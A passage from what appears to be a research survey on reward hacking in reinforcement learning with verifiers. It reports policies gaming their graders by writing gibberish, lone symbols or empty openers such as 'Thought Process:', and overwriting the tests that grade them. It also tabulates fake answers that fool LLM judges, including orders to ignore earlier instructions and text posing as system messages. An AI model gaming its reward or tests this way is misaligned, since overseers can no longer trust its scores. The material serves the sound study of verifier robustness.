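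With a model-based verifier, a trigger and a correct answer both earn 1, so $b$ equals $r$ and the ratio is the policy's chance of solving the problem, which is below 1 unless the policy always solves it. A trigger that always works and replaces the solution, such as made-up program output, therefore earns more reward on average than an honest attempt. "Certainly" can come before a real solution, so it removes the reward for improving without replacing the solution. Bottman and Oblomkov's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and they note that dividing by it moves the threshold.

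### When verifier reward rises while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an exact condition for reward to rise while correctness falls. They assume that the verifier stays the same throughout training and never rejects a correct response. Let $a$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $h$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The training reward is $a$, and true correctness is $a(1-h)$, which changes at the rate

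$$(1-h)\,\frac{da}{dt} - a\,\frac{dh}{dt}$$

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses, and the second is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted responses is wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some part of training if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment. For example, if acceptance rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 0.20 to 0.40, correctness falls from 0.40 to 0.36. If the wrong share had risen only to 0.30, correctness would have increased to 0.42.

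They also derive when the wrong share grows. Write $s_W$, $s_C$ and $s_R$ for the average directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make accepted wrong responses, correct responses and rejected responses more likely. The wrong share grows when

$$(s_W - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_R) + h\,\lVert s_W - s_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term measures a side effect of learning to favour correct responses over rejected ones, which may also lead the policy to favour accepted wrong responses over correct ones, or do the reverse. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $h$ because accepted wrong responses contribute to each update in proportion to their share. Exploitation can therefore reinforce itself. In a small simulated task, correctness rose throughout training when the wrong share started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell from the start when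 it started at 0.5. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger's initial frequency can decide the outcome.

In a test on a real language model, Moya and colleagues asked the policy to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct examples, 30% wrong examples that the verifier accepted, and 40% rejected examples. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's test responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the fine-tuning had already taught the policy the exploit, the experiment shows how an exploit spreads but not how easily a policy would find one.

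Moya and colleagues also prove that the prompts, responses and verdicts recorded in training look the same whether every accepted response is correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart. A person reading the responses can, because they have information about correctness that the verdicts lack. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust the updates, 95.2% of test responses were correct.

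The proofs treat training as a smooth, continuous process. They also assume no false negatives, which rarely holds for a language model. If a verifier rejects correct responses, correctness has another term, and the reward and correctness can diverge in ways the condition does not cover.

### Optimistic and pessimistic verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) looked for verifier properties that predict damage before training starts. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, cited features of a request to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked it. A program could work out exactly which features determined the decision, so the researchers had a true score for every explanation. They trained the policy for 150 steps with this score as the reward and with seven kinds of degraded verifier.

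The exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs. One degraded verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. Another verifier checked only the final decision. Almost every response passed, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy nothing to learn from, and the true score ended at 0.714. Verifiers that used outdated rules did no harm, with true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, because they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order.

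Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each verifier on prepared explanations, without involving a policy. They measured how often it preferred the worse of two explanations and whether, on average, it scored explanations too high (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). At the same rate of wrong preferences, and after allowing for steps without a learning signal, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The researchers fitted this relation after seeing the first set of runs. When they repeated the experiment with different software, the direction of the effect replicated but its size did not. The ratio was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5, and the padding exploit lowered the true score by 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 originally.

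In one run, Claude Haiku, a general-purpose language model, acted as part of the verifier. It read each explanation and listed the features the explanation cited, while the rest of the reward stayed exact. Using this judge did no measurable harm. The resulting policy had a true score of 0.865 on 96 held-out cases, and policies trained on the exact reward averaged 0.871 on the same cases. The results also list a verifier score of 1.000, but that score comes from training and isn't directly comparable with the held-out score. Arunkumar and colleagues had expected the judge to fail because, at the start of training, it scored explanations at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. In a test they ran after training, the judge preferred the worse explanation only 9.0% of the time and scored slightly low on average, which helps explain why it did not fail.

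This is weak evidence that language-model judges hold in general. It comes from a single run of 1,200 responses, 8 per step, and a trigger that occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses would have had only an 11% chance of appearing. The judge also only identified which features an explanation cited, and never decided whether an answer was right.

### Whether natural errors behave like planted ones

Planted triggers are simpler than natural ones because they follow a rule that ignores the question, and the phrase experiment used only phrases that the policy already wrote fairly often. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers may have several weaknesses at once and that these may depend on the question. Their tests show that errors can interact. When they combined the "Certainly" trigger with a rule that rejected English answers, even those containing the trigger, Qwen switched to Chinese,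 stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed.

Natural errors can be harmless for the policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the source of the earlier programming experiment with incomplete tests, places such tests well inside the region where J is positive, since they still separate right from wrong programs on average. As the theory predicts, training did not amplify the errors. The share of wrong programs that passed fell in one of the three sets of runs and stayed flat in the other two, even after twice as much training. But close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that could have been identified in advance from the tests.

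Wrong reference answers are another natural source of error. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey replaced correct references with the policy's own wrong answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Gupta and Joshi count this as an error that the policy cannot trigger, because the mistake is in the stored answer. Consistent with this, the accuracy loss grew steadily with the error rate.

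Other natural errors behave like the worst planted ones, as in the collapses that Huang, Zhao and Li and their colleagues observed with model-based verifiers. Rule-based checkers can have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the policy had to infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tested only whether the policy labelled the examples correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard problems. The training reward diverged from true performance after about 250 steps.

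The policy's earlier training also affects which weaknesses it finds. In a study where policies could overwrite the tests that graded them, researchers trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their correctness collapsed. Two of eight models without this earlier training also learned to cheat, but their correctness plateaued instead. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that raising a trigger's initial frequency makes exploitation more damaging.

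These natural cases support Gupta and Joshi's claim that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than their rate, but they don't show how to predict collapse. Egashira and colleagues could compute a trigger's frequency and conditional advantage because they had chosen the trigger. With a natural verifier, researchers often discover the trigger only by reading the output of a failed run. Gupta and Joshi list a theory of exploitable errors as the field's largest open problem.

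## Small verifiers fine-tuned to match answers

Most of the evidence on small fine-tuned verifiers in training comes from one set of experiments, in which the same policy learned from several verifiers on the same questions. With one verifier, the policy ended up writing single symbols and gibberish, while with another it was still improving when the run ended. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes these experiments. *From Accuracy to Robustness* is another version of the same paper, with some different benchmark scores.

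### One policy and five ways of checking it

Huang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not yet tuned to follow instructions, on DeepscaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with short reference answers. They capped each response at 8,192 tokens during training, then averaged the policy's scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

In the baseline run, the Hugging Face rules alone decided the reward. The other four runs used hybrid verifiers, each with a different model as the second stage:

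- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model with no training as a verifier, which had the highest precision on DeepscaleR of the three general-purpose models of that size they tested
- R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model after fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues
- general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another team had fine-tuned on many subjects
- xVerify-3B-Ia, a 3-billion-parameter model, also from another team, that returns only a verdict

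The researchers fine-tuned a verifier because, before fine-tuning, the model tended to overthink easy comparisons. They trained it for three passes on its verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's, hoping to make its reasoning shorter and more focused.

### Accuracy before training

By the usual measures, the fine-tuning worked. The table shows precision and recall on the answers that the rules had rejected.

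| Model | Precision, four datasets | Recall, four datasets | Precision, DeepscaleR | Recall, DeepscaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73. On DeepscaleR, the data for the main training run, recall improved but precision did not. The gain in precision came from the other three datasets, mostly from Skywork-OR1, where precision rose from 0.52 to 0.66.

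These figures imply that the verifiers rarely accepted ordinary wrong answers. On DeepscaleR, random guessing had a precision of 0.07, so only about 7% of the answers the rules rejected were correct. At that share, the fine-tuned verifier's precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.58 mean it accepted roughly 2% of the wrong answers. The same calculation gives about 1.6% for the untrained model and a little under 1% for xVerify.

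The verifiers look even more alike when combined with the rules. On DeepscaleR, the hybrid's precision was 0.986 with the untrained model, 0.983 with the fine-tuned one, 0.992 with xVerify and 0.994 with general-verifier. A developer choosing between the first two on these numbers would probably have picked the fine-tuned one for its slightly higher recall (0.973 against 0.968).

### The collapse

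The run with the fine-tuned verifier looked normal for about 450 steps. Then its training reward surged while the oracle reward and benchmark accuracy fell. In the runs with the rules alone and with the untrained model, the training reward stayed close to the oracle reward.

Most of the responses that fooled the verifier were either a single character, such as the opening brace that it interpreted as a set containing the right number, or a long string of random characters. In one example, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy submitted well over a hundred random letters, digits and punctuation marks. The verifier copied out the string and declared the two answers equivalent without giving any argument. The fine-tuning was meant to shorten the verifier's reasoning, which may have contributed to these errors, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

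The policy had probably found particular symbols and strings that passed far more often than the ones the researchers tried. In tests outside training, the fine-tuned verifier accepted meaningless symbols 29.5% of the time and random strings 10.6% of the time. A policy that wrote only such responses and passed at those rates would have had a training reward below 0.3. But the reward in the collapsing run rose, and the reward in the xVerify run on the same data was above 0.5 at the same stage.

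The same acceptance rates suggest that the exploit could have started on questions where most of the policy's responses failed. A symbol that passes about 30% of the time earns more reward than an average response only on questions where fewer than about 30% of responses pass. DeepscaleR may have many such questions, since close to half of the policy's responses were still failing at step 450 in the xVerify run. Huang and colleagues did not trace which questions the exploit began on.

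The fine-tuned verifier also failed in two other settings, so the collapse on DeepscaleR was not limited to one run. On Skywork-OR1, where the rules miss more correct answers and a model that recovers those lost rewards should help most, the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.5 on the benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for the policy trained with the rules alone.

### Benchmark scores at the policy's best

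The two versions of the paper give different benchmark averages for the best checkpoint of each DeepscaleR run:

| Second stage | Average in *From Accuracy to Robustness* | Average in *Pitfalls*, graded by rules | Average in *Pitfalls*, graded by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules alone) | 55.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | 57.3 | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
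| general-verifier | 57.0 | 57.8 | 60.0 |

In *Pitfalls*, the fine-tuned verifier appears to beat the rules by 3.0 points, almost as much as the untrained model does. Of those 3.0 points, 2.5 come from AMC 2023, a small set of competition problems, where the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored 77.5 and the one trained with rules scored 62.5. Scores on that benchmark move in steps of 2.5 points, which fits a set of 40 problems, so the difference is six problems. If the two policies had tied on AMC 2023, the average for the fine-tuned verifier would have been 55.6, which happens to be its figure in the other version. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the policy trained with it scored slightly below the one trained with rules.

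The untrained model's gain is better supported. Under rule grading, its policy beat the rule-trained one on all six benchmarks, though by only 0.3 points on OlympiadBench. Some of the gain still depends on the grader. When GPT-4o graded the same policies, the untrained model's lead over the rules fell from 3.2 points to 2.0. The change was largest on Minerva Math, where the rules often reject correct answers. The rule-trained policy was the weakest of the four on that benchmark under rule grading, at 37.5, but the strongest under GPT-4o grading, at 53.3.

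A comparison with SimpleRL-Zoo also suggests that the rules limited what the policy could learn. That earlier project trained the same base model on easier problems and a tenth as much data, and averaged 54.5. More and harder data brought almost no improvement when the reward came from rules alone. Huang and colleagues attribute the later gain to the model in the hybrid verifier, which lets the policy learn from answers the rules cannot parse.

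### Two verifiers that held

xVerify-3B-Ia has the best-documented run without a collapse. Huang and colleagues report the two rewards at seven checkpoints, together with the policy's score on AIME 2024, a competition paper on which the untrained policy scored 0.3:

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 15.2 |
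| 300 | 0.5233 | 0.5203 | 18.6 |
| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 17.2 |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 16.2 |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 19.3 |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 21.7 |

The gap between the rewards never exceeded 0.004 and did not grow. The AIME score dipped between steps 300 and 400 but was highest at the end. The run was longer than the 450 steps that the fine-tuned verifier took to fail. At 8,192 responses per step, it produced about 4.5 million responses, and xVerify judged all except those that the rules had already accepted.

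The training reward was slightly above the oracle at every checkpoint in the table, by around three responses in a thousand, which is too few to have affected the result. Either xVerify accepted a few more wrong answers than it rejected correct ones, or GPT-4o was a little too strict. xVerify and GPT-4o could still both be accepting the same kind of wrong answer. The improved AIME score is evidence against this, because a policy that was learning to fool the verifier would be unlikely to get better at an unseen competition exam at the same time.

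The evidence on general-verifier is less clear. Huang and colleagues sort their hybrid runs into those with and without signs of reward hacking, but in discussing the training runs they describe hacking only for their own fine-tuned verifier. They mention the general-verifier run because it produced no better policy than the run with the untrained model as verifier, despite general-verifier's far better precision and recall. Since they don't describe hacking in that run, it seems to have held.

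That result applies only to the hybrid. When Li and colleagues used general-verifier on its own, all five runs collapsed, and a developer who knew only Huang's result would have had no warning.

### Why the contrast does not isolate a cause

It is tempting to conclude from these runs that one property, such as size or written reasoning, decides whether a verifier holds. The four models differ in too many ways for that:

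| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | general-verifier | xVerify-3B-Ia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
| Fine-tuning for checking | none | about 20,000 examples | many subjects | about 190,000 examples |
| Reasons before verdict | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sees the question | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Result on DeepscaleR | held | collapsed | no hacking described | held |

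xVerify and the collapsed verifier differ in size, in fine-tuning data and in whether they reason before the verdict, and they also started from different base models. Their contrast fits the idea that direct verdicts are safer than written reasoning, which is how Huang and colleagues interpret their results. It fits equally well with the idea that a larger model or more training data makes a verifier safer. The other two verifiers weaken each of these explanations if it is meant as the whole story. The untrained model and general-verifier both reason before the verdict and both have 1.5 billion parameters, and neither showed the collapse in this set-up.

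The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between the untrained model and its fine-tuned version, which share their architecture, size and starting weights. But the researchers changed the prompt as well as the weights. Only the fine-tuned verifier was given the question. The untrained model's prompt also includes an instruction to answer 0 if the extracted answer is nonsensical, and gives a random string as an example. This difference bears on the collapse because the fine-tuned verifier, which later accepted random strings, had no such instruction.

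This doesn't show that the prompt caused the collapse, since a small model may ignore the instruction anyway. It would take little compute to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training by running the fine-tuned verifier with the other prompt, or the untrained model with this one.

The verifiers also differ in how they generate text. In the static tests, both reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 sampled their output with some randomness, while the other verifiers always chose the most probable next token. If the training runs used the same settings, the collapsed verifier could pass a wrong answer once and fail it the next time, whereas xVerify would always give it the same verdict. A verifier with fixed verdicts should be easier to exploit once the policy finds a weakness, because a wrong answer that passes once will pass every time. Since xVerify held, the policy probably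 never found one.

Huang and colleagues show one training curve for each verifier on each dataset. The fine-tuned verifier collapsed in all three settings, which is good evidence that it is exploitable. A single run without a collapse is much weaker evidence that xVerify holds up, since another random seed might have given a different result.

### Testing the verifiers with fake answers

Huang and colleagues tested how easily the verifiers could be fooled by writing 13 types of fake answer and trying them on 471 problems from DeepscaleR. Each verifier was given the real question and reference answer, with a fake answer in place of the policy's. The table gives the percentage of fake answers that each verifier accepted, for seven of the types and for the average over all 13.

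| Type of fake answer | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | general-verifier | xVerify-3B-Ia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone symbol | 23.6 | 29.5 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 random characters | 20.8 | 10.6 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| A claim that an AI knows the answer is correct | 21.7 | 35.0 | 22.1 | 0.2 |
| A claim to have checked the answer | 25.5 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 1.1 |
| A fake final verdict | 5.3 | 16.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
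| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 10.0 | 23.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Text posing as a system message | 1.7 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Average of all 13 types | 12.3 | 18.8 | 7.7 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning made the model easier to fool with 11 of the 13 types of deceptive text. The largest change was for text made to look like a system message, which the model almost never accepted before fine-tuning and accepted about a third of the time afterward. The training examples were ordinary answers from language models, so the verifier was not trained to reject text written to deceive it.

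Fine-tuning halved the verifier's acceptance of random strings, from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet gibberish was one of the two exploits that the policy used against the fine-tuned verifier. The untrained model and general-verifier both accepted random strings more often than the collapsed verifier did, and the untrained model's run showed no gap between the rewards. Acceptance of lone symbols matched the outcome slightly better, since the collapsed verifier accepted the most, but the untrained model's rate was only six percentage points lower.

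One explanation is that a policy can exploit a verifier with a single string or symbol that passes nearly every time, and an average acceptance rate can hide such a string. A verifier that accepts only one peculiar kind of random string would have a low average acceptance rate on this test but still be easy to exploit. Chance could also have played a part. A policy that has learned to write tidy mathematical answers rarely writes random characters, and if it never happened to write a string that passed, the verifier would look sound.

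xVerify resisted these tricks better than the other verifiers in the tests. It accepted none of the 471 random strings and about one of the 471 lone symbols. The smaller version, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted an average of 0.1% over all 13 types, so resistance to these tricks doesn't depend on size within that family. Even with zero acceptances in 471 trials, the true rate could be up to about 0.6%, and a policy that writes millions of responses can find weaknesses far rarer than that. The tests also covered only fakes the researchers thought of. Several contained the phrase "Final Decision: Yes", although the printed prompts ask for a 1 or a 0, so the tests may understate how well a fake verdict in the right format would work.

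A verifier that rejects nearly all the probes, as xVerify does, is probably harder to exploit. Among verifiers that accept 8% to 19% of fake answers on average, the acceptance rate did not predict which run would fail. Gupta and Joshi correctly report that the fine-tuned reasoning verifier was hacked in these runs and the direct-verdict one was not, but the two verifiers in between are the reason not to generalize from that result.

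### TinyV and the use of a small model as an auditor

Other teams have used small verifiers as rewards, though mostly with less scrutiny of the verifier during training. The closest parallel to Huang's hybrid is TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reviews the answers the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that it improved the policy's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points over rules alone. The untrained model in *From Accuracy to Robustness* added a similar 2.3 points, which makes it more believable that a small second-stage model brings a real, modest gain. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported, so it is unclear whether some of its extra rewards went to wrong answers, or how close the policy came to finding a trigger.

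In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used TinyV to estimate how often the rule-based verifier rejects correct answers, then adjusted the training updates for the whole batch accordingly. This exposes TinyV less to exploitation than having it assign rewards.

The method works as follows. Suppose the rules accept 400 responses and reject 600. The researchers send a random tenth of the rejections, 60 responses, to TinyV, and it judges 5 of them correct. Scaling up by ten gives an estimate of 50 correct responses that the rules missed. If the 400 acceptances are all correct, the estimated false-negative rate is 50/450, or about 0.11. Cai and colleagues smooth this estimate over recent steps and call it $\hat\rho_1$. Each response then gets a weight that depends on the rules' verdict:

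$$w = \begin{cases} \hat\rho_1 & \text{if the rules accept} \\ \hat\rho_1 - 1 & \text{if the rules reject} \end{cases}$$

In the example, accepted responses get a weight of +0.11 and rejected ones −0.89. A correct response passes the rules 89% of the time, so its average weight is 0.89 × 0.11 − 0.11 × 0.89 = 0. A wrong response almost always fails, so its average weight is strongly negative. The policy improves because wrong responses become less likely, and the correct responses that the rules reject no longer make correct responses less likely on average.

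The design also limits exploitation, because TinyV's verdict on a response never becomes that response's reward. If the policy learned to write gibberish that TinyV always accepted, the estimate in the example would rise to 600/1,000, or 0.6, and rejected responses would get −0.4 instead of −0.89. Training would still make the gibberish less likely, though more slowly, because the weight of a rejected response cannot be positive while the estimated rate is below 1. In a hybrid verifier, the same gibberish would get the full reward.

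Cai and colleagues add the weights after the point where GRPO normally compares responses within a group. Rescaling a yes-or-no reward before that step would have no effect, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. They tested the method on policies of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and averaged the results over five random seeds. According to Gupta and Joshi, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers made the false negatives depend on the answer's format. With real verifiers, corrections of this type gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a plain rule-based reward, about as much as TinyV gains as a direct second opinion. The method assumes that every correct response is equally likely to be rejected, which is not true of rules that fail on particular formats. Gupta and Joshi also found no test of it against false positives that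 a policy can exploit.

### Other small verifiers used as rewards

xVerify has a second result as a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which it was far more accurate than the Hugging Face rules at classifying answers, but a policy trained with it scored only 0.8 points higher. The same study offers a possible reason for the small gain. Policies trained with the rules learned to put their final answers in the box that the rules look for, and so avoided some of the false negatives that a model would have repaired. A verifier's advantage on a fixed set of answers can shrink during training because the policy adapts to the weaker verifier too.

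In a study that Gupta and Joshi list among those on noisy rewards, the policy's progress plateaued when it trained against a 4-billion-parameter verifier. Its best reward was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier. No collapse was reported, and two verifiers are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences between them.

Small verifiers can also be too strict. AceMath-7B-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its J is 0.59, and the theory of random errors predicts that a verifier with this J would slow learning without causing collapse. But the researchers made the wrong responses in that test by corrupting correct ones. A policy in training can write other kinds of wrong responses, so the 2.0% rate is weak evidence of how the model would perform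 against such a policy.

Two teams published less about how their verifiers behaved in training, though others have since reused them. Xueguang Ma and colleagues built general-verifier for the project *General-Reasoner*, which trains policies across many subjects. Yi Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to extend training against verifiers beyond mathematics. Huang and colleagues observe that work of this kind explored model-based verifiers without studying their strengths and limits in depth. A better policy after training shows that the verifier was useful, but not whether the reward became a less accurate measure of correctness during training.

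Gupta and Joshi searched for studies up to September 2026. Of the 16 studies in their table of training outcomes, only the one by Huang and colleagues compares rules with a judge fine-tuned to match answers. Gupta and Joshi note that, across all the stronger verifiers, the gains in training are small and researchers rarely report the verifiers' false positives.

The first five runs in the table below are from Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy on DeepscaleR. The last three are from Gupta and Joshi's survey, and a dash marks a detail that the survey does not give.

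| Verifier | Policy | Run length | Independent check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face rules alone | Qwen2.5-7B | past step 450 | GPT-4o, six benchmarks | held, with many false negatives |
| Rules, then R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | Qwen2.5-7B | past step 450 | GPT-4o, six benchmarks | held |
| Rules, then R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | past step 450 | GPT-4o, six benchmarks | collapsed from about step 450 |
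| Rules, then general-verifier | Qwen2.5-7B | about three days | GPT-4o, six benchmarks | no hacking described; collapsed in all five runs of Li and colleagues as the only check |
| Rules, then xVerify-3B-Ia | Qwen2.5-7B | 550 steps | GPT-4o, AIME 2024 | held |
| Rules, then TinyV | – | – | accuracy only; TinyV's false positives unreported | gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points over rules |
| xVerify | – | – | accuracy | gain of 0.8 points over rules |
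| 4-billion-parameter verifier | – | – | – | plateau |

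## Large prompted judges and the effect of size

The simplest remedy for a small verifier that a policy can fool is a larger one, and older research gives some reason to expect this to work. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained reward models of many sizes to imitate one fixed model, whose scores stood in for human judgement, then optimised policies against the imitations. The fixed model's score for a policy's responses rose at first, then fell as the policy exploited the imitation's errors. The score peaked higher when the imitation was larger.

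Those reward models were trained on labels from the fixed model, which also scored the result, so larger ones imitated that model more closely. A prompted judge has had no such training, and extra parameters give it many abilities besides comparing two answers. In at least one training run, a very large prompted judge failed faster than the small fine-tuned verifier.

### A collapse against a 72-billion-parameter judge

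Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to reward a policy that started as Qwen2.5-7B. The policy went once through 30,000 questions from the web-sourced collection WebInstructSub and wrote four responses to each, so the judge judged about 120,000 responses in total. By comparison, the policy that broke the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on mathematics problems had written about 3.7 million responses by the time the rewards separated.

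The training algorithm was REINFORCE, which weights each response by its own reward instead of comparing it with other responses to the same question. Zhao and colleagues normalised the rewards and added a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Despite the penalty, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy had moved from the starting model, surged.

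After training, the policy responded to 5,000 new questions. For 94.26% of them, its whole response was "Thought Process:". Another 3.00% of the responses were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were variants of that sentence. None of these responses contains an answer, yet the judge marked about 90% of them correct, although its prompt told it to return NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. A reader can therefore classify this run as a collapse without an oracle.

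The policy settled on "Thought Process:", although the judge accepted another phrase slightly more often. In later tests on five benchmarks, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 79% of the time on average and the single word "Solution" 82% of the time. The policy probably settled on "Thought Process:" because it already wrote that phrase more often. In another part of the study, the researchers prompted a model to solve a problem and "give your thought process". If the training prompt was similar, many responses would have opened with "Thought Process:" from the start. This would fit the experiments with planted triggers, in which a phrase's initial frequency helped determine whether the policy collapsed.

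An acceptance rate of 79% also makes it hard for further training to move the model away from the exploit. By the end of the run, about 90% of the empty responses passed, so a correct answer could earn at most about 0.1 more reward on average than an empty one.

### Which judges accept responses with no content

To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten responses with no content. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon, and six were openings of solutions: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five test sets. Three sets covered mathematics, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to competition problems (AIME), and two covered general subjects (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning).

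The table shows how often general-purpose models accepted these responses. The last column gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and human annotators on 500 ordinary responses, where the study reports it.

| Judge | Average accepted (%) | Worst single case (%) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 92.0 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
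| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | – |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | – |

A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers poorly predicts whether it will accept contentless ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the annotators nearly as well as GPT-4o did but accepted contentless responses more than four times as often. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with them less well than Qwen2.5-72B did but accepted contentless responses much less often.

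The model's family matters more here than its size. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size, but their rates are 76.9% and 12.6%, respectively. Within the Llama family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters changed the rate by less than four percentage points.

The proprietary models, which date from 2024 and 2025, had lower averages but were weak in different places. GPT-4o was easiest to fool on school arithmetic, accepting 21.5% of the contentless responses there and only 3.6% on the competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 4.7% on arithmetic and 28.2% on the competition problems. It accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH questions. An average over test sets therefore does little to predict which weaknesses a policy would find on a particular set of training questions.

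Blocking the ten responses by name would not solve the problem, because a policy that wrote many similar openings would come across several others that work. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones with embeddings close to those of the three English openers, then tried six of them on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as correct on 50.0% of the GSM8K questions and "Solution:" on 36.6%, but "The solution" on only 7.6%.

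### The uneven effect of size

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with seven models of the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on ordinary answers rose with every increase in size. Acceptance of contentless responses rose, fell and rose again as size increased, on all five test sets. The study gives most of these acceptance rates only in a plot, so the second column below describes those in words.

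| Qwen2.5 model | Accepts contentless responses | Accuracy on VerifyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | least of all seven | 55.2 |
| 1.5B | much more | 84.0 |
| 3B | much more | 88.4 |
| 7B | 12.6% | 89.1 |
| 14B | low | 92.4 |
| 32B | rising again | 93.3 |
| 72B | 66.8% | 94.3 |

The smallest model's low rate does not mean it judges well, since its agreement with human annotators was 0.10, barely above chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it compares strings literally and returns NO when they differ. They think the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters detect loose similarities but cannot check them, so they return YES too often, while those with 7 and 14 billion can make the comparison properly.

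They hypothesize that the two largest models may act as "self-solvers". Such a judge answers the question itself, finds that its answer matches the reference and returns YES without comparing the reference with the response. They occasionally noticed Claude Sonnet 4 doing this, but rarely saw it in other models.

### Removing the question

If the judge is solving the question itself, removing the question from the prompt should prevent that. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a prompt that contained only the response and the reference answer. The table gives the average percentage of contentless responses that each judge accepted.

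| Test set | 72B, with question | 72B, without | 7B, with question | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
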